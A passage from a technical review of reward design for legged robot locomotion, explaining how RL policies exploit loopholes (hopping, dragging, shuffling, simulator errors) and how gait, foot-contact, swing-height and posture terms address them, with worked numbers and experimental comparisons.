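The velocity-tracking term contains only horizontal velocity, so bouncing up and down doesn't change it directly. Flight can even help, because once both feet leave the ground, almost nothing pushes the trunk forwards or backwards, and its horizontal speed stays nearly constant until landing. A robot that takes off at the commanded speed earns almost full tracking reward for the whole flight.

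A score based on average speed is even more permissive than one that tracks velocity at each step. Suppose the command is 1 m/s and a robot spends half its time at 0.5 m/s and half at 1.5 m/s. Its average speed matches the command exactly, but with σ² = 0.25 the velocity-tracking term gives it only exp(−1), or 0.37, at each step. Velocity tracking discourages this surging, but neither score discourages bouncing at a steady forward speed.

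The missing term can be a penalty on vertical speed. The Go1 reward described earlier subtracts twice the square of the trunk's vertical speed. A hop with 0.2 seconds of flight starts at an upward speed of 0.98 m/s and raises the trunk by about 5 cm. The penalty averages 0.64 per step during the flight, which is large compared with the 1.5 earned for perfect velocity tracking. A hop with 0.1 seconds of flight raises the trunk by only 1.2 cm and has an average penalty of 0.16 per step, so shallow hopping could still increase the total reward if it improved other terms enough.

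*Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) shows that a walking reward needs few changes to become a hopping reward. To train two-legged hopping on purpose, the researchers replaced the penalty on vertical speed with a reward for upward speed and stopped limiting the knee and forward hip joints, leaving the other terms unchanged.

Hopping can also be easier to learn than walking. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition* (2020) distinguishes the two gaits by timing, with the legs half a cycle apart in walking and together in hopping. A policy can hop by sending both legs the same commands, but to walk it has to move them differently and balance on one foot while the other swings. This may help explain why Margolis and Agrawal found pronking, the four-legged hop, easy to learn. It doesn't explain why they found bounding harder, since a bound also moves legs in pairs.

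Several experiments suggest that the search for a policy is part of the cause. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018) collects entries from a 2017 competition to make a simulated human body run. One team's early policies jumped like kangaroos. The team suspected poor exploration, so it made the policy repeat each action for several simulation steps and got its first policies that really walked. This plausibly helped because random changes at every step mostly cancel out, while a repeated action lasts long enough to swing a leg.

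*Models of benthic bipedalism* (2020) reports about fifty training runs on a model of the little skate, a fish that walks along the seabed on two leg-like fins. The reward combined distance travelled with energy used. An alternating gait emerged in 70% of the runs and earned the highest reward. The other runs therefore ended with movements that earned less reward, though the settings and reward weights varied between runs.

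Digit's original reward seems to have allowed both hopping and walking, and the way the policy explored helped decide between them. Van Marum and colleagues found five separate ways to turn the hop into a walk. One left the reward alone and tuned the random variation in the policy's actions during training. The others were a reward for trunk height, a clock that sets the rhythm of the steps, a reward for changes in foot contact, and a reward for having only one foot on the ground. They found the one-foot reward the most reliable, and it needed no tuning.

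Bounding can persist even under the usual penalty on pitching, the forward and backward rocking of the trunk. When Bellegarda and Ijspeert trained a policy to choose gaits that minimised the pitch rate, it still chose the bound some of the time.

The clearest drawback of hopping is its energy use. Margolis and Agrawal's pronk used nearly twice as much power as their trot. Van Marum and colleagues point out that an efficient gait extends battery life and reduces wear from torque and impacts. A hopping robot can also face the wrong way. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a humanoid that hopped while facing backwards scored well on a walking task.

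### Dragging

A robot can drag a leg and still track its commanded velocity because the reward depends on the total thrust and not on which legs supply it. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested a six-legged robot that searched for a fast gait after each injury. It reached a median speed of 0.32 m/s undamaged, 0.22 m/s with one leg unpowered and 0.17 m/s with two legs missing. An intact robot commanded to walk at 0.2 m/s could therefore leave one leg idle and still match the command. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes a harder case in which both hind legs of a Go2 fail and the robot has to drag its body. Dragging is sensible for that robot, but it is degenerate when the legs work, as with the dragged hind legs described in *ROOT*.

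The usual effort penalties may be too weak to prevent dragging. Suppose a dragged foot carries a tenth of the robot's weight and the coefficient of friction is 0.6. Friction then resists the motion with a force equal to 6% of the robot's weight, and the other legs have to push that much harder. This adds 0.06 to the cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times distance). If the extra push raised the torque in one joint from 10 to 15 newton-metres, the torque penalty in the Go1 reward would grow by 0.025 per step, less than 2% of the reward for perfect velocity tracking. Dragging also reduces the penalties on joint acceleration and on changes in the policy's output, because the joints of the dragged leg barely move.

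The most direct remedy is a penalty on sliding feet. *A Robust Quadruped Robot with Twisting Waist for Flexible Motions* uses

r = c × Σ Cᵢ‖vᵢ‖²

The sum runs over the four feet. Cᵢ indicates whether foot i is touching the ground, vᵢ is its horizontal velocity, and c is a weight, negative for a penalty. Only a foot that moves while touching the ground contributes, so planted and swinging feet add nothing. A foot dragged at 1 m/s adds c at every time step. At 0.2 m/s it adds only 0.04c, so a weight that prevents dragging at normal speeds may not prevent it at slow ones.

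A robot can also avoid this penalty by holding the idle leg in the air and walking on the others. Excluding that gait requires a term that makes every leg take steps. Other parts of the leg can drag too. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, the quadruped's lower legs scraped along the ground when it walked backwards, until the researchers penalised contact at the thighs and calves.

Two-legged robots can also learn to rely mostly on one leg. *PhoneBot* (2026) describes a small humanoid that kept its left foot in front and its right foot behind, with most of the load and motor torque on the right leg. The robot's body is symmetrical, so nothing mechanical favoured that side. The researchers corrected the gait by adding a copy of every recorded movement to the training data with left and right swapped, so that a gait favouring one leg also trained the policy as if it had favoured the other. The robot then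 stopped depending on a single leg to walk.

One team in Kidziński and colleagues' collection used the same method. Without it, their model sometimes learned to use the muscles of only one leg while the other "just follows". Another team's runners never bent one of their legs. The team added a reward for bending the knees, a preference missing from the original reward. This improved the gait and made training much faster.

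A reward can also require symmetry directly. Ding and colleagues penalise differences in joint movement between legs that are supposed to move together, which discourages limping. The penalty affects only the legs it compares. In a trot, for example, it compares the two legs within each diagonal pair but not one pair with the other.

Other joints can sit idle for the same reason. *S-Cheetah* (2026) describes a quadruped with a motorised spine that should help it run. The paper argues that velocity tracking and power penalties tend to produce small or irregular spine movements, because the legs can meet the velocity target without the spine's help. It calls this reward hacking and adds a reward for moving the spine. An idle spine mainly wastes hardware, but an idle leg also leaves the other legs to carry its share of the load. This matters most on a robot like PhoneBot, whose motors have little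 torque to spare.

### Older cases and simulator errors

Such behaviour predates modern reinforcement learning. In 1994 Karl Sims published work on simulated creatures made of connected blocks. A program varied their bodies and controllers over many generations and kept the ones with the best scores. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that when Sims first scored creatures on their average speed over the ground for ten simulated seconds, they evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted to go further. When a uniform pole tips over, its centre of mass ends up half the pole's length away, so growing taller raised the score without any walking.

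Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, with friction and muscle forces turned off until its centre of mass stopped falling. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* also mentions outtakes showing "unexpected methods of cheating".

The other well-known case comes from Cully and colleagues, who used a simulated six-legged robot to build a large collection of gaits before any damage occurred. They sorted the gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. With five levels for each of six feet, there were 15,625 combinations, and for each one the program searched for the gait that travelled furthest in five seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the team expected to find nothing for the combination in which no foot touched the ground, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

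Both cases arose because the score left out a preference, in Sims's case that the creatures use their limbs and in the six-legged robot's case that it stay upright. Lehman and colleagues attribute the creatures' behavior to a misspecified score, but they count elbow walking as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. That seems fair because the program's task was to fill every combination it could, though the same gait would be degenerate if the task had been to walk normally.

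Other ways of moving exploit errors in the simulator. Some of Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, which exploited errors in the physics calculation and gave them free energy. Lehman and colleagues also describe soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator repeatedly pushed them back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift along quickly. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping at the ground, set a minimum body size and changed how the time step was calculated.

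More accurate physics would remove the drifting, but it wouldn't stop a tall creature from falling over. Shuffling, hopping and dragging are physically possible too, so they generally occur because the reward omits a preference or the search was incomplete. The simulator can still affect how much reward these gaits earn. For example, if simulated friction is lower than real friction, a robot loses less reward by dragging a foot in training than it would on a real floor.

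## Gait and rhythm terms: rewarding which feet touch the ground and when

Engineers can rule out many unwanted gaits by adding reward terms based on foot contact. The simplest common term rewards the time feet spend in the air. More detailed terms compare foot contacts with rules about their order or with a contact schedule, which specifies which feet should touch the ground at each point in the step cycle.

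### Time in the air

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the quadruped ANYmal to cross stairs, slopes and obstacles in under 20 minutes. Eight of their nine reward terms covered the body, the joints and collisions. The ninth was

r = Σ (t_air − 0.5)

The sum runs over the four feet, and t_air is the time in seconds that a foot has spent in the air. Rudin and colleagues added this term to encourage longer steps, which they found more visually appealing. *MARG* (2025), which trains quadrupeds to cross gaps, uses the same formula.

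In the usual version, the robot receives a reward each time a foot lands, equal to the foot's time in the air minus 0.5 seconds. If a foot takes f strides per second and spends a fraction s of its time in the air, each swing lasts s/f seconds, so the foot adds f × (s/f − 0.5), or s − 0.5f, to the reward per second.

| Movement of one foot | Strides per second | Fraction of time in the air | Reward per second |
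|---|---|---|---|
| Quick shuffle | 4 | 0.1 | −1.9 |
| Ordinary trot | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slow, long steps | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Dragged without lifting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Held up, with a brief touch every three seconds | 0.33 | About 1 | +0.83 |

The term therefore works well against shuffles made of many quick steps. With Rudin and colleagues' weights, the quick shuffle on four feet loses about 0.3 per second, while perfect velocity tracking earns 1. A steadier trunk might earn back only a few hundredths.

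The table also shows how a robot can exploit the air-time term. A dragged foot never lands, so it avoids the penalty that an ordinary trotting foot receives. Rudin and colleagues' policies always converged on a trot, but often with faults such as a dragging leg or a trunk that was too high or too low. The air-time term can't fully explain the dragging, because at their weights, dragging one leg would reduce the penalty by only about 0.02 per second. Rudin and colleagues removed the faults by tuning the weights.

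When a reward increases with the time a foot spends in the air, a robot earns even more by holding a leg up than by taking long steps. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* limits this with a reward that grows with the length of a swing or stance up to 0.2 seconds and falls to zero beyond 0.25 seconds, so the robot gains nothing by keeping a leg up or down for long.

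Neither version compares one foot with another, so a pronk earns as much as a trot with the same swing time. This matters most for two-legged robots. When Rudin and colleagues applied their method to one, Cassie, it walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot. Van Marum and colleagues use a similar reward, given at every time step if the robot had exactly one foot on the ground at some point in the previous 0.2 seconds. This window allows both feet to be down briefly between steps. Two-footed hopping doesn't earn the reward, but hopping on one leg would.

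### A planned rhythm

A contact schedule lets the reward depend on which foot is down as well as on how long it stays up. *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, by Siekmann, Godse and colleagues, builds such a reward from the force on each foot and the foot's speed, which together distinguish stance from swing. Penalizing force on a foot during its planned swing makes the robot lift it, and penalizing speed during planned stance makes the robot plant it.

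Let φ be the position in the step cycle, running from 0 to 1 and then starting again. Let S(φ) be 1 when the plan puts the foot in swing and 0 when it puts the foot in stance. The reward for one foot is

r(φ) = −S(φ) × F − (1 − S(φ)) × V

F and V measure the foot's force and speed on a scale from 0 to 1. In the general form, each term is the product of a coefficient, a phase indicator and a measurement. The formula above sets the coefficients to −1 for force in swing and speed in stance, and to 0 for speed in swing and force in stance.

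For two legs, the reward sums the same expression over both feet, with φ shifted by each foot's offset. The offsets differ by half a cycle for walking or running and are equal for hopping. A separate ratio sets how much of the cycle each foot spends in swing.

Suppose a walking plan has a one-second cycle, with each foot in swing for half of it. The left foot should be off the ground for the first half-second and the right foot for the next half-second. To keep the arithmetic simple, each violation reduces the reward by 1 per second for as long as it lasts.

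| Movement | Cost of force in planned swing | Cost of speed in planned stance | Total per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating walk, in time with the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hopping with both feet together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Standing still | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quick shuffle, four strides a second, each foot down 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dragging both feet | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The hop receives a penalty of 0.5 while both feet are in the air, because the right foot should be planted, and another 0.5 while both are down, because the right foot should be swinging. Changing the hopping rhythm doesn't help, because the plan always has one foot up and the other down, so one foot is always wrong if they move together. When both feet drag, the foot that should be swinging carries force and the foot that should be planted moves, so both are always wrong.

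A good walk that runs half a cycle late would also receive a penalty of 2. The policy therefore needs timing information, and Siekmann and colleagues give it two clock signals, one for each foot, along with the planned proportions of swing and stance. They also treat the switching times between swing and stance as random and use the average reward, so a foot that lands slightly early is penalized only a little.

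The actual penalties rise smoothly from 0 towards 1. The force penalty is 1 − exp(−f²/100), with f in newtons, which gives 0.63 at 10 N and 0.98 at 20 N. The speed penalty is 1 − exp(−2v²), with v in metres per second, so a planted foot sliding at 1 m/s gets 0.86 but one sliding at 0.2 m/s gets only 0.08. Dragging both feet slowly therefore gets a penalty of about 1.08 per cycle, instead of the 2 it would get if the penalties were all-or-nothing. This is still much more than the penalty for walking, because the foot that should be swinging carries force.

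Siekmann and colleagues trained separate policies for Cassie to walk, run, hop and skip by changing only the schedule, and the gaits carried over to the real robot. A single policy for several gaits was harder to train. When commanded to hop, such policies often stuttered or walked unevenly, while policies trained only to hop did not. Because the schedule alone did not stop the gaits from blending, the researchers separated them by adding a penalty on the distance between the feet that applies only during hopping commands.

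### Swing height

A robot can follow the schedule perfectly and still shuffle. Suppose each foot rises 2 mm at the start of its planned swing, glides forward and lands on time. The foot carries no force in swing and doesn't move in stance, so the penalty is 0, the same as for a walk with well-lifted feet. The same thing happens when engineers compute steps by optimisation instead of learning them. *Whole-Body Walking Generation using Contact Parametrization* (2020) notes that a valid solution may raise the swinging foot by only a few millimetres, since the planner is given the shape of the ground in advance. *DeepWalk* (2021), which trains a two-legged robot, warns similarly about learned policies that have no term for foot clearance.

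The usual remedy compares each foot's height with a target. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses

r = c × Σ (hᵢ − h*)² × √‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the height of foot i, h* is the target height, vᵢ is the foot's horizontal velocity, and c is a negative weight. The speed factor removes the penalty when the foot is planted and makes it strongest around the middle of the swing.

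*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) applies a one-sided version to a simulated human. The penalty is zero when the foot is above 3 cm. Below that, it is 100 times the square of the shortfall in metres, times the foot's horizontal speed. At 1 m/s, the penalty is 0.078 for a foot 2 mm above the ground and 0.01 for a foot 2 cm above it. Because speed multiplied by time is distance, the total for a foot at constant height depends only on the shortfall and how far the foot travels, so shorter or slower steps don't avoid the penalty.

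Rewarding foot height directly, instead of penalising a shortfall, creates other loopholes. *DeepWalk* reports that maximising foot height led its robot to walk on the outer edges of its feet, so the reward also had to include the foot's sideways tilt. *What the Elevation Map Cannot See* (2026) rewards a humanoid for lifting its feet over hazards, but makes the reward depend on horizontal speed so that the robot can't earn it by holding a foot still in the air.

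On uneven ground, foot clearance has to be measured against the surrounding terrain rather than a fixed level. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) counts a swinging foot as clear only if it is higher than every scanned point around it, and rewards the fraction of swinging feet that are clear. On perfectly flat ground, a very low swing could still pass this test, because it requires no margin.

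*Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) shows why contact timing and foot height need separate reward terms. Its humanoid earns a reward when each foot's contact matches the planned schedule, and a foot counts as touching the ground if the force on it exceeds 1 N. A foot 1 mm up and a foot 10 cm up both count as off the ground, so the reward has a second term for swing height.

### Eight adjustable parameters

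Margolis and Agrawal trained one policy in which the foot-contact schedule, swing height and several posture targets are all adjustable. The policy receives eight behaviour parameters along with the velocity command, and the reward depends on how well the robot matches those parameters.

| Parameter | Range in training |
|---|---|
| Three timing offsets between pairs of feet | 0 to 1 cycle |
| Step frequency | 1.5 to 4 strides a second |
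| Trunk height | 0.10 to 0.45 m |
| Trunk pitch | −0.4 to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees either way) |
| Stance width | 0.05 to 0.45 m |
| Swing height | 0.03 to 0.25 m |

The three offsets select the gait. Then (0, 0, 0) gives a pronk, (0.5, 0, 0) gives a trot, (0, 0.5, 0) gives a bound, and (0, 0, 0.5) gives a pace. Intermediate values blend these gaits, such as (0.25, 0, 0), which gives a gallop.

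At each time step, the program advances a clock by the commanded step frequency, applies the offsets and computes whether each foot should be down. This value changes smoothly between 0 and 1 at the boundaries between stance and swing, and half of each cycle is stance. As in Siekmann and colleagues' reward, the robot loses reward for force on a foot in planned swing and for movement of a foot in planned stance. Another term penalises the squared difference between actual and commanded swing height. The lowest commanded height is 3 cm, so this term always penalises the shuffle, which lifts the feet only millimetres.

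Some parameters could conflict with the task. For example, a reward for keeping the left and right feet a fixed distance apart would penalise a robot that has to move its feet sideways in a fast turn. Margolis and Agrawal instead use the Raibert heuristic to calculate each foot's landing position from the body's velocity and the contact schedule, and adjust the stance width around that position.

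The learned policy followed its schedule closely. On flat ground and on platforms it had not trained on, all four gaits scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for keeping force off swinging feet and at least 0.97 for keeping planted feet still. An operator also used the parameters to lower the real Go1's trunk so it could crawl under a bar 22 cm high, and to raise its swing height so it could climb stairs and curbs. The policy without gait terms could not pass under the bar.

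No single setting was best for everything. A trot at two strides a second made high speeds harder to reach. At 3 m/s, the robot used 98 watts with three strides a second, 104 with two and 114 with four. The parameters also cover only gaits with two beats per cycle, so they can't describe a four-beat walk, in which each foot lands separately.

### Gait rules as a sequence of poses

DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, specify the order of foot contacts instead of the timing of each leg. They use a reward machine, a small diagram of states. Certain combinations of feet on and off the ground move the robot from one state to the next and earn a reward.

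The machine for a trot has two states. In one, the robot has to get only its front-left and back-right feet in the air. Doing so moves the machine to the other state, in which only the other two feet have to be in the air. None of the researchers' six gaits needs more than five states. The gaits include a four-beat walk and two that the researchers describe as new.

At every time step, the robot earns an ordinary walking reward, which includes velocity tracking, small effort penalties and the 0.5-second air-time term. When it reaches the next pose, the program multiplies that step's reward by 1,000. Repeating a pose earns no bonus, so the robot has to alternate poses to keep earning it.

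This bonus would encourage the robot to step as fast as possible. DeFazio and colleagues prevent that by setting a minimum number of time steps between pose changes, usually between 6 and 12. At 50 time steps a second, this limits a trot with two pose changes per cycle to about 4.2 strides a second with a minimum of 6, or 2.1 with a minimum of 12. An operator can change the minimum while the robot is walking. They also count a foot as in the air only when it is more than 3 cm up, so the robot can't collect the bonus with tiny lifts.

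The policy receives the machine's current state as an input, which identifies the next pose. Training was slower for every gait without this input. Replacing it with 12 time steps of past observations did not help, probably because the policy then had to learn which past contacts mattered.

All six gaits transferred to a real Unitree A1 quadruped. In simulation, the bound used more than twice as much energy per metre as the trot on flat ground. The trot used the least energy on most terrains, but the pace used less on steep slopes. The robot fell least often with the walk on every terrain except a gentle downhill slope.

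A pose sequence constrains the gait less than a contact schedule does, because it doesn't specify what the feet do between poses. If the pose changes every six time steps and the walking reward is otherwise constant, 99.5% of the total reward comes from the moments when the pose changes. A robot could in principle match the commanded velocity at those moments and ignore it in between, although a heavy trunk can't change speed much in a tenth of a second.

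### Rules about stretches of time

Some properties of a gait, such as the share of time spent on diagonal pairs of feet, can only be measured over a period of time. *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) expresses them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. Each statement has a robustness, the margin by which the robot satisfies or violates it, and this margin can serve as a reward.

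For example, one rule limits each joint's torque to 18 newton-metres throughout a recent window. If the highest torque in the window is 15, the robustness is +3. If one joint briefly reaches 20, the robustness falls to −2 and stays there until that moment leaves the window.

The gait rules use the same principle. For a trot, diagonal legs must move together, exactly two feet must be down for a minimum share of the time, and when two feet are down, they must usually be a diagonal pair. For a bound, the robot must spend minimum shares of the time in flight, on its front feet alone and on its hind feet alone. Another rule limits diagonal contacts. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and took the thresholds from 50 simulated expert runs for each of three speed ranges. None of the rules measures swing height, so a trot with low steps could pass if its contacts were right.

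The follow-up, *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), tests whether language models can write such rules. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 each received a task description and a list of permitted logical expressions. They proposed the form of each rule but not its numbers, which again came from expert runs. The researchers discarded any rule that the expert runs violated more than half the time. They then combined the margins of the remaining rules into scores for safety, velocity tracking and movement pattern, and used PPO to train policies on a simulated Barkour, Google's quadruped.

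The researchers tried two versions of the task, one with no prescribed gait and one that required a walking trot up to 0.7 m/s, a trot up to 1.7 m/s and a bound above that. They compared the language models' rules with rules they wrote by hand, the standard hand-engineered Barkour reward, and Text2Reward, in which a language model (here GPT-5.5) writes the reward code directly. As a reference, they also switched between three specialised expert policies according to speed.

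Each policy ran 20 times for ten seconds at each of nine speeds: 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 m/s in the walking range; 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 m/s in the trotting range; and 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s in the bounding range. A run succeeded if the average forward speed after the first second was within 15% of the command. The researchers judged separately whether the main contact pattern matched the prescribed gait. The table lists the speeds in m/s at which every run succeeded and those at which the gait matched.

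| Source of the reward | All runs succeeded, no gait prescribed | All runs succeeded, gait prescribed | Correct gait when prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered Barkour reward | 0.3–1.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hand-written rules | Not tested | 0.3–2.1 | 0.3–2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 rules | 0.3–2.1 | 0.3–1.6 | 0.3–1.3, partly at 1.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 rules | 0.3–1.3 | 0.3–2.1 | 1.6–2.1 |
| Text2Reward | 0.3–2.1 | 0.3–1.6 | 0.3–0.7 |
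| Switching between experts | Not tested | 0.3–1.6 | 0.3–1.6 |

When no gait was prescribed, the policies from GPT-5.5's rules and from Text2Reward stayed upright and met the speed target in every run. Both used a bound-like gait at all nine speeds. Even at 0.3 m/s, the robot moved its legs rapidly and its body bounced up and down, which the researchers describe as visibly unnatural.

Measuring energy use would not have revealed the problem either. At 0.3 m/s, Text2Reward's bouncing gait had a cost of transport of 0.91, almost the same as the expert walk's 0.92. The policy from the hand-written rules walked correctly at that speed, but its cost of transport was more than twice as high, at 2.10.

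Prescribing the gait had mixed results. Qwen's rules had failed in every run at 1.6 m/s and above. With a prescribed gait, they produced a policy that succeeded at every speed but used the wrong gait at all five speeds from 0.3 to 1.3 m/s. GPT-5.5's rules gave the right gait at low speeds but missed the speed target in every run at 1.9 m/s and above. Text2Reward's success rate also fell to 0% at 1.9 m/s and above, and the robot did not stay up in any run at those speeds. Only the hand-written rules passed both the success and gait tests at every speed, although in the earlier paper they succeeded in only 70% of runs at 2.1 m/s.

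The length of the window may explain some of Qwen's wrong gaits, because a window of one time step shows which feet are down but very little about rhythm. In the earlier paper, policies trained on the hand-written rules met the speed target in almost every run with windows from 1 to 20 steps, but they reproduced the right gaits consistently only with windows of at least 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds. In the follow-up, the average success of Qwen's rules fell from 100% with a window of 1 step to 27.8% with 30. The researchers chose each model's window by its performance in validation, and they apparently chose one step for Qwen, since the reported energy figures for its policy match that window.

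The success rates come from simulation, and the researchers judged the gaits themselves. Still, the two measures differ enough to show that a policy can pass every speed test without using the intended gait.

### Fixed gaits on stairs

A prescribed gait can also prevent a robot from adapting. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning*, tested this on a real Go1 climbing stairs. They compared a basic reward for velocity tracking and smooth movement, the same reward with gait terms adapted from Margolis and Agrawal, and their own two-stage method. Each percentage below comes from five sets of trials.

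| Step height | Basic reward | Basic reward with gait terms | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| 15 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 20 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |

Li and colleagues argue that the gait terms constrained the robot too tightly for it to discover movements that could cross obstacles. Adding gait terms also almost halted a simulated six-legged robot's progress to harder terrain during training. But under the basic reward, the six-legged robot kept its body low on 20 cm stairs and used an irregular gait in which two of its legs barely touched the ground.

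The weights may have contributed to the harm. Li and colleagues' reward gives linear velocity tracking a weight of 1, each of the two schedule terms a weight of 4, and foot placement a weight of 10. A robot that breaks its rhythm to get over a step can therefore lose more reward than it gains by moving forward. The experiment doesn't show that every gait term would do the same harm.

Their two-stage method also keeps the gait. The robot first learns on flat ground with the gait terms, and the researchers record 9.6 seconds of its movement. On rough terrain, they replace the gait terms with a reward for resembling the recording. In simulation, the six-legged robot kept its pattern of alternating legs on stairs but changed its step frequency as needed. This suggests that the fixed timing hindered the robot more than the pattern did.

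Van Marum and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Digit when they compared their one-foot reward with a clock-based reward like the one Siekmann and colleagues introduced. The one-foot policy withstood forward and backward pushes better while standing. A clock-based reward encourages the feet to stay still during standing, which discourages the quick step that might prevent a fall. But the clock-based policy followed speed commands more accurately. At a command of 1 m/s, it averaged 1.04 m/s on the real robot, while the one-foot policy averaged 1.13 m/s. The difference between simulated and real speed was also a third as large with the clock, so a fixed rhythm may help a policy transfer to hardware.

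Engineers can keep some of this benefit by fixing only part of the rhythm. *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards* (2024) enforces the step frequency but lets stance and swing each take between 30% and 70% of the cycle without a significant penalty. When a robot needs support, it can then keep a foot down longer without losing the overall rhythm.

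Adjustable parameters offer more freedom, but a person or another controller has to set them. Margolis and Agrawal's robot relied on an operator to make it lift its feet higher for stairs. Atasever and colleagues chose the gait from the commanded speed alone. Their policy based on the hand-written rules was trained on flat ground, and it climbed shallow stairs in 4 of 20 trials and descended them in 11. They suggest also using the slope and roughness of the ground to choose the gait.

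## Posture terms and forbidden behaviours: penalties and hard constraints

A contact schedule fixes when each foot touches the ground, but a robot can follow it while crouching, leaning, scraping its shins or slamming its feet down. Engineers discourage these behaviours with penalties on posture and contact. The table lists the usual penalties, and its last column gives the size of an example penalty at each time step under the weights in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, where perfect velocity tracking earns 5.

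| Term | Quantity penalised | Gait it discourages | Example and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body height | (h − h₀)² | Crouching | Not part of this reward |
| Tilt | ‖g_xy‖ | Leaning, walking nose-down | 10 degrees: 0.87 |
| Joint deviation | Σ‖qᵢ − q₀ᵢ‖ | Splayed legs, twisted joints | 0.1 radians at all 12 joints: 0.90 |
| Foot slip | Σ Cᵢ‖vᵢ‖ | Skating, dragging a foot | One foot at 0.2 m/s: 0.20 |
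| Thigh or shin contact | Number of parts touching | Kneeling, scraping | One thigh: 10; one shin: 1 |
| Sideways drift | ‖v_y‖ | Walking like a crab | 0.1 m/s, through velocity tracking: 0.48 |
| Impact force | Σ Fᵢ² | Stamping | One foot at 200 newtons: 0.80 |

Here h is the trunk's height, v_y is its sideways velocity, and q is a joint angle. A subscript 0 marks a preferred value. For foot i, Cᵢ is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise, vᵢ is the foot's horizontal velocity, and Fᵢ is the force on it.

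The tilt term uses a unit vector that points straight down, expressed in the body's frame. The vector's x-y part, g_xy, is zero when the trunk is level and has a length equal to the sine of the tilt angle. The sine is also zero at 180 degrees, so a robot on its back gets no tilt penalty. Another rule, such as a ban on the trunk touching the ground, is needed to exclude that posture.

This slip penalty uses the foot's speed, whereas the version described earlier used the speed squared. A foot dragged at 0.2 m/s therefore receives a fifth of the penalty for one dragged at 1 m/s, instead of a twenty-fifth, so slow dragging is discouraged more strongly.

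This reward has no separate term for drift because velocity tracking already covers sideways speed. The tracking term is exp(−error), without the usual square, so it isn't flat at its target and even a slow drift noticeably lowers the reward.

### Terms borrowed from human walking

Humanoids need further terms, because a gait can be upright and level yet unlike a person's. In *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion*, Peng, Bao and Zhou (2025) trained the G1 to stand, walk and run. They note that learned motions often look too crouched, and reward an extended knee during stance.

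When a knee is bent, its motor must supply torque to hold up the body. Suppose the thigh and shin are each 0.3 m long, the foot is directly below the hip, and the leg carries 350 newtons. If both segments lean 20 degrees from vertical, the knee is about 0.10 m from the line of force and its motor must supply 36 newton-metres. At 5 degrees it supplies only 9. The straight-knee reward applies in stance because a leg that stayed straight while swinging would tend to drag its foot. A separate foot-clearance term discourages dragging.

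Peng and colleagues also reward coordinated arms and legs, with

r = −L² − 0.4(L_left − L_right)²

L is the whole body's angular momentum about the vertical axis, and L_left and L_right are the arms' contributions. The difference is small when one arm swings forwards while the other swings back, because both turn the body the same way. If both arms swing forwards together, their contributions oppose each other and the penalty grows.

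Some of these terms would be harmful in the wrong gait. A penalty on trunk and joint motion steadies a standing robot, but during walking it would reward standing still. Peng and colleagues therefore switch terms on and off according to the commanded gait. The real G1 stood, walked and stopped with this policy, but it ran only in simulation. They tested the terms together, so it is unclear from the results how much the straight-knee reward contributed.

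### More reward for worse walking

In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, Singh and Makhabel (2026) trained MicroDuck, a two-legged robot 25 cm tall and weighing 800 grams, to walk on simulated slopes of 2 to 10 degrees. Their reward penalised sideways drift and unwanted turning, with weights of −2.5 and −1.5. To test the effect of these penalties, they removed both and trained the robot again.

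| Reward earned | With straight-line penalties | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | 1.77 | 2.40 |
| Turning-rate tracking | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| Staying upright | 3.28 | 3.21 |
| Air time | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Pose | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Total, including penalties | 6.96 | 7.26 |

Without the penalties, the robot drifted sideways across the slopes, yet its total reward rose by 4%. Singh and Makhabel call this reward hacking and note that the total rises partly because the reward has fewer penalties to subtract. Fewer penalties can't explain the whole rise, because the sum of the five terms in the table, which both rewards share, also rose from 7.69 with the penalties to 8.42 without them. A fair comparison would score both policies with the full reward.

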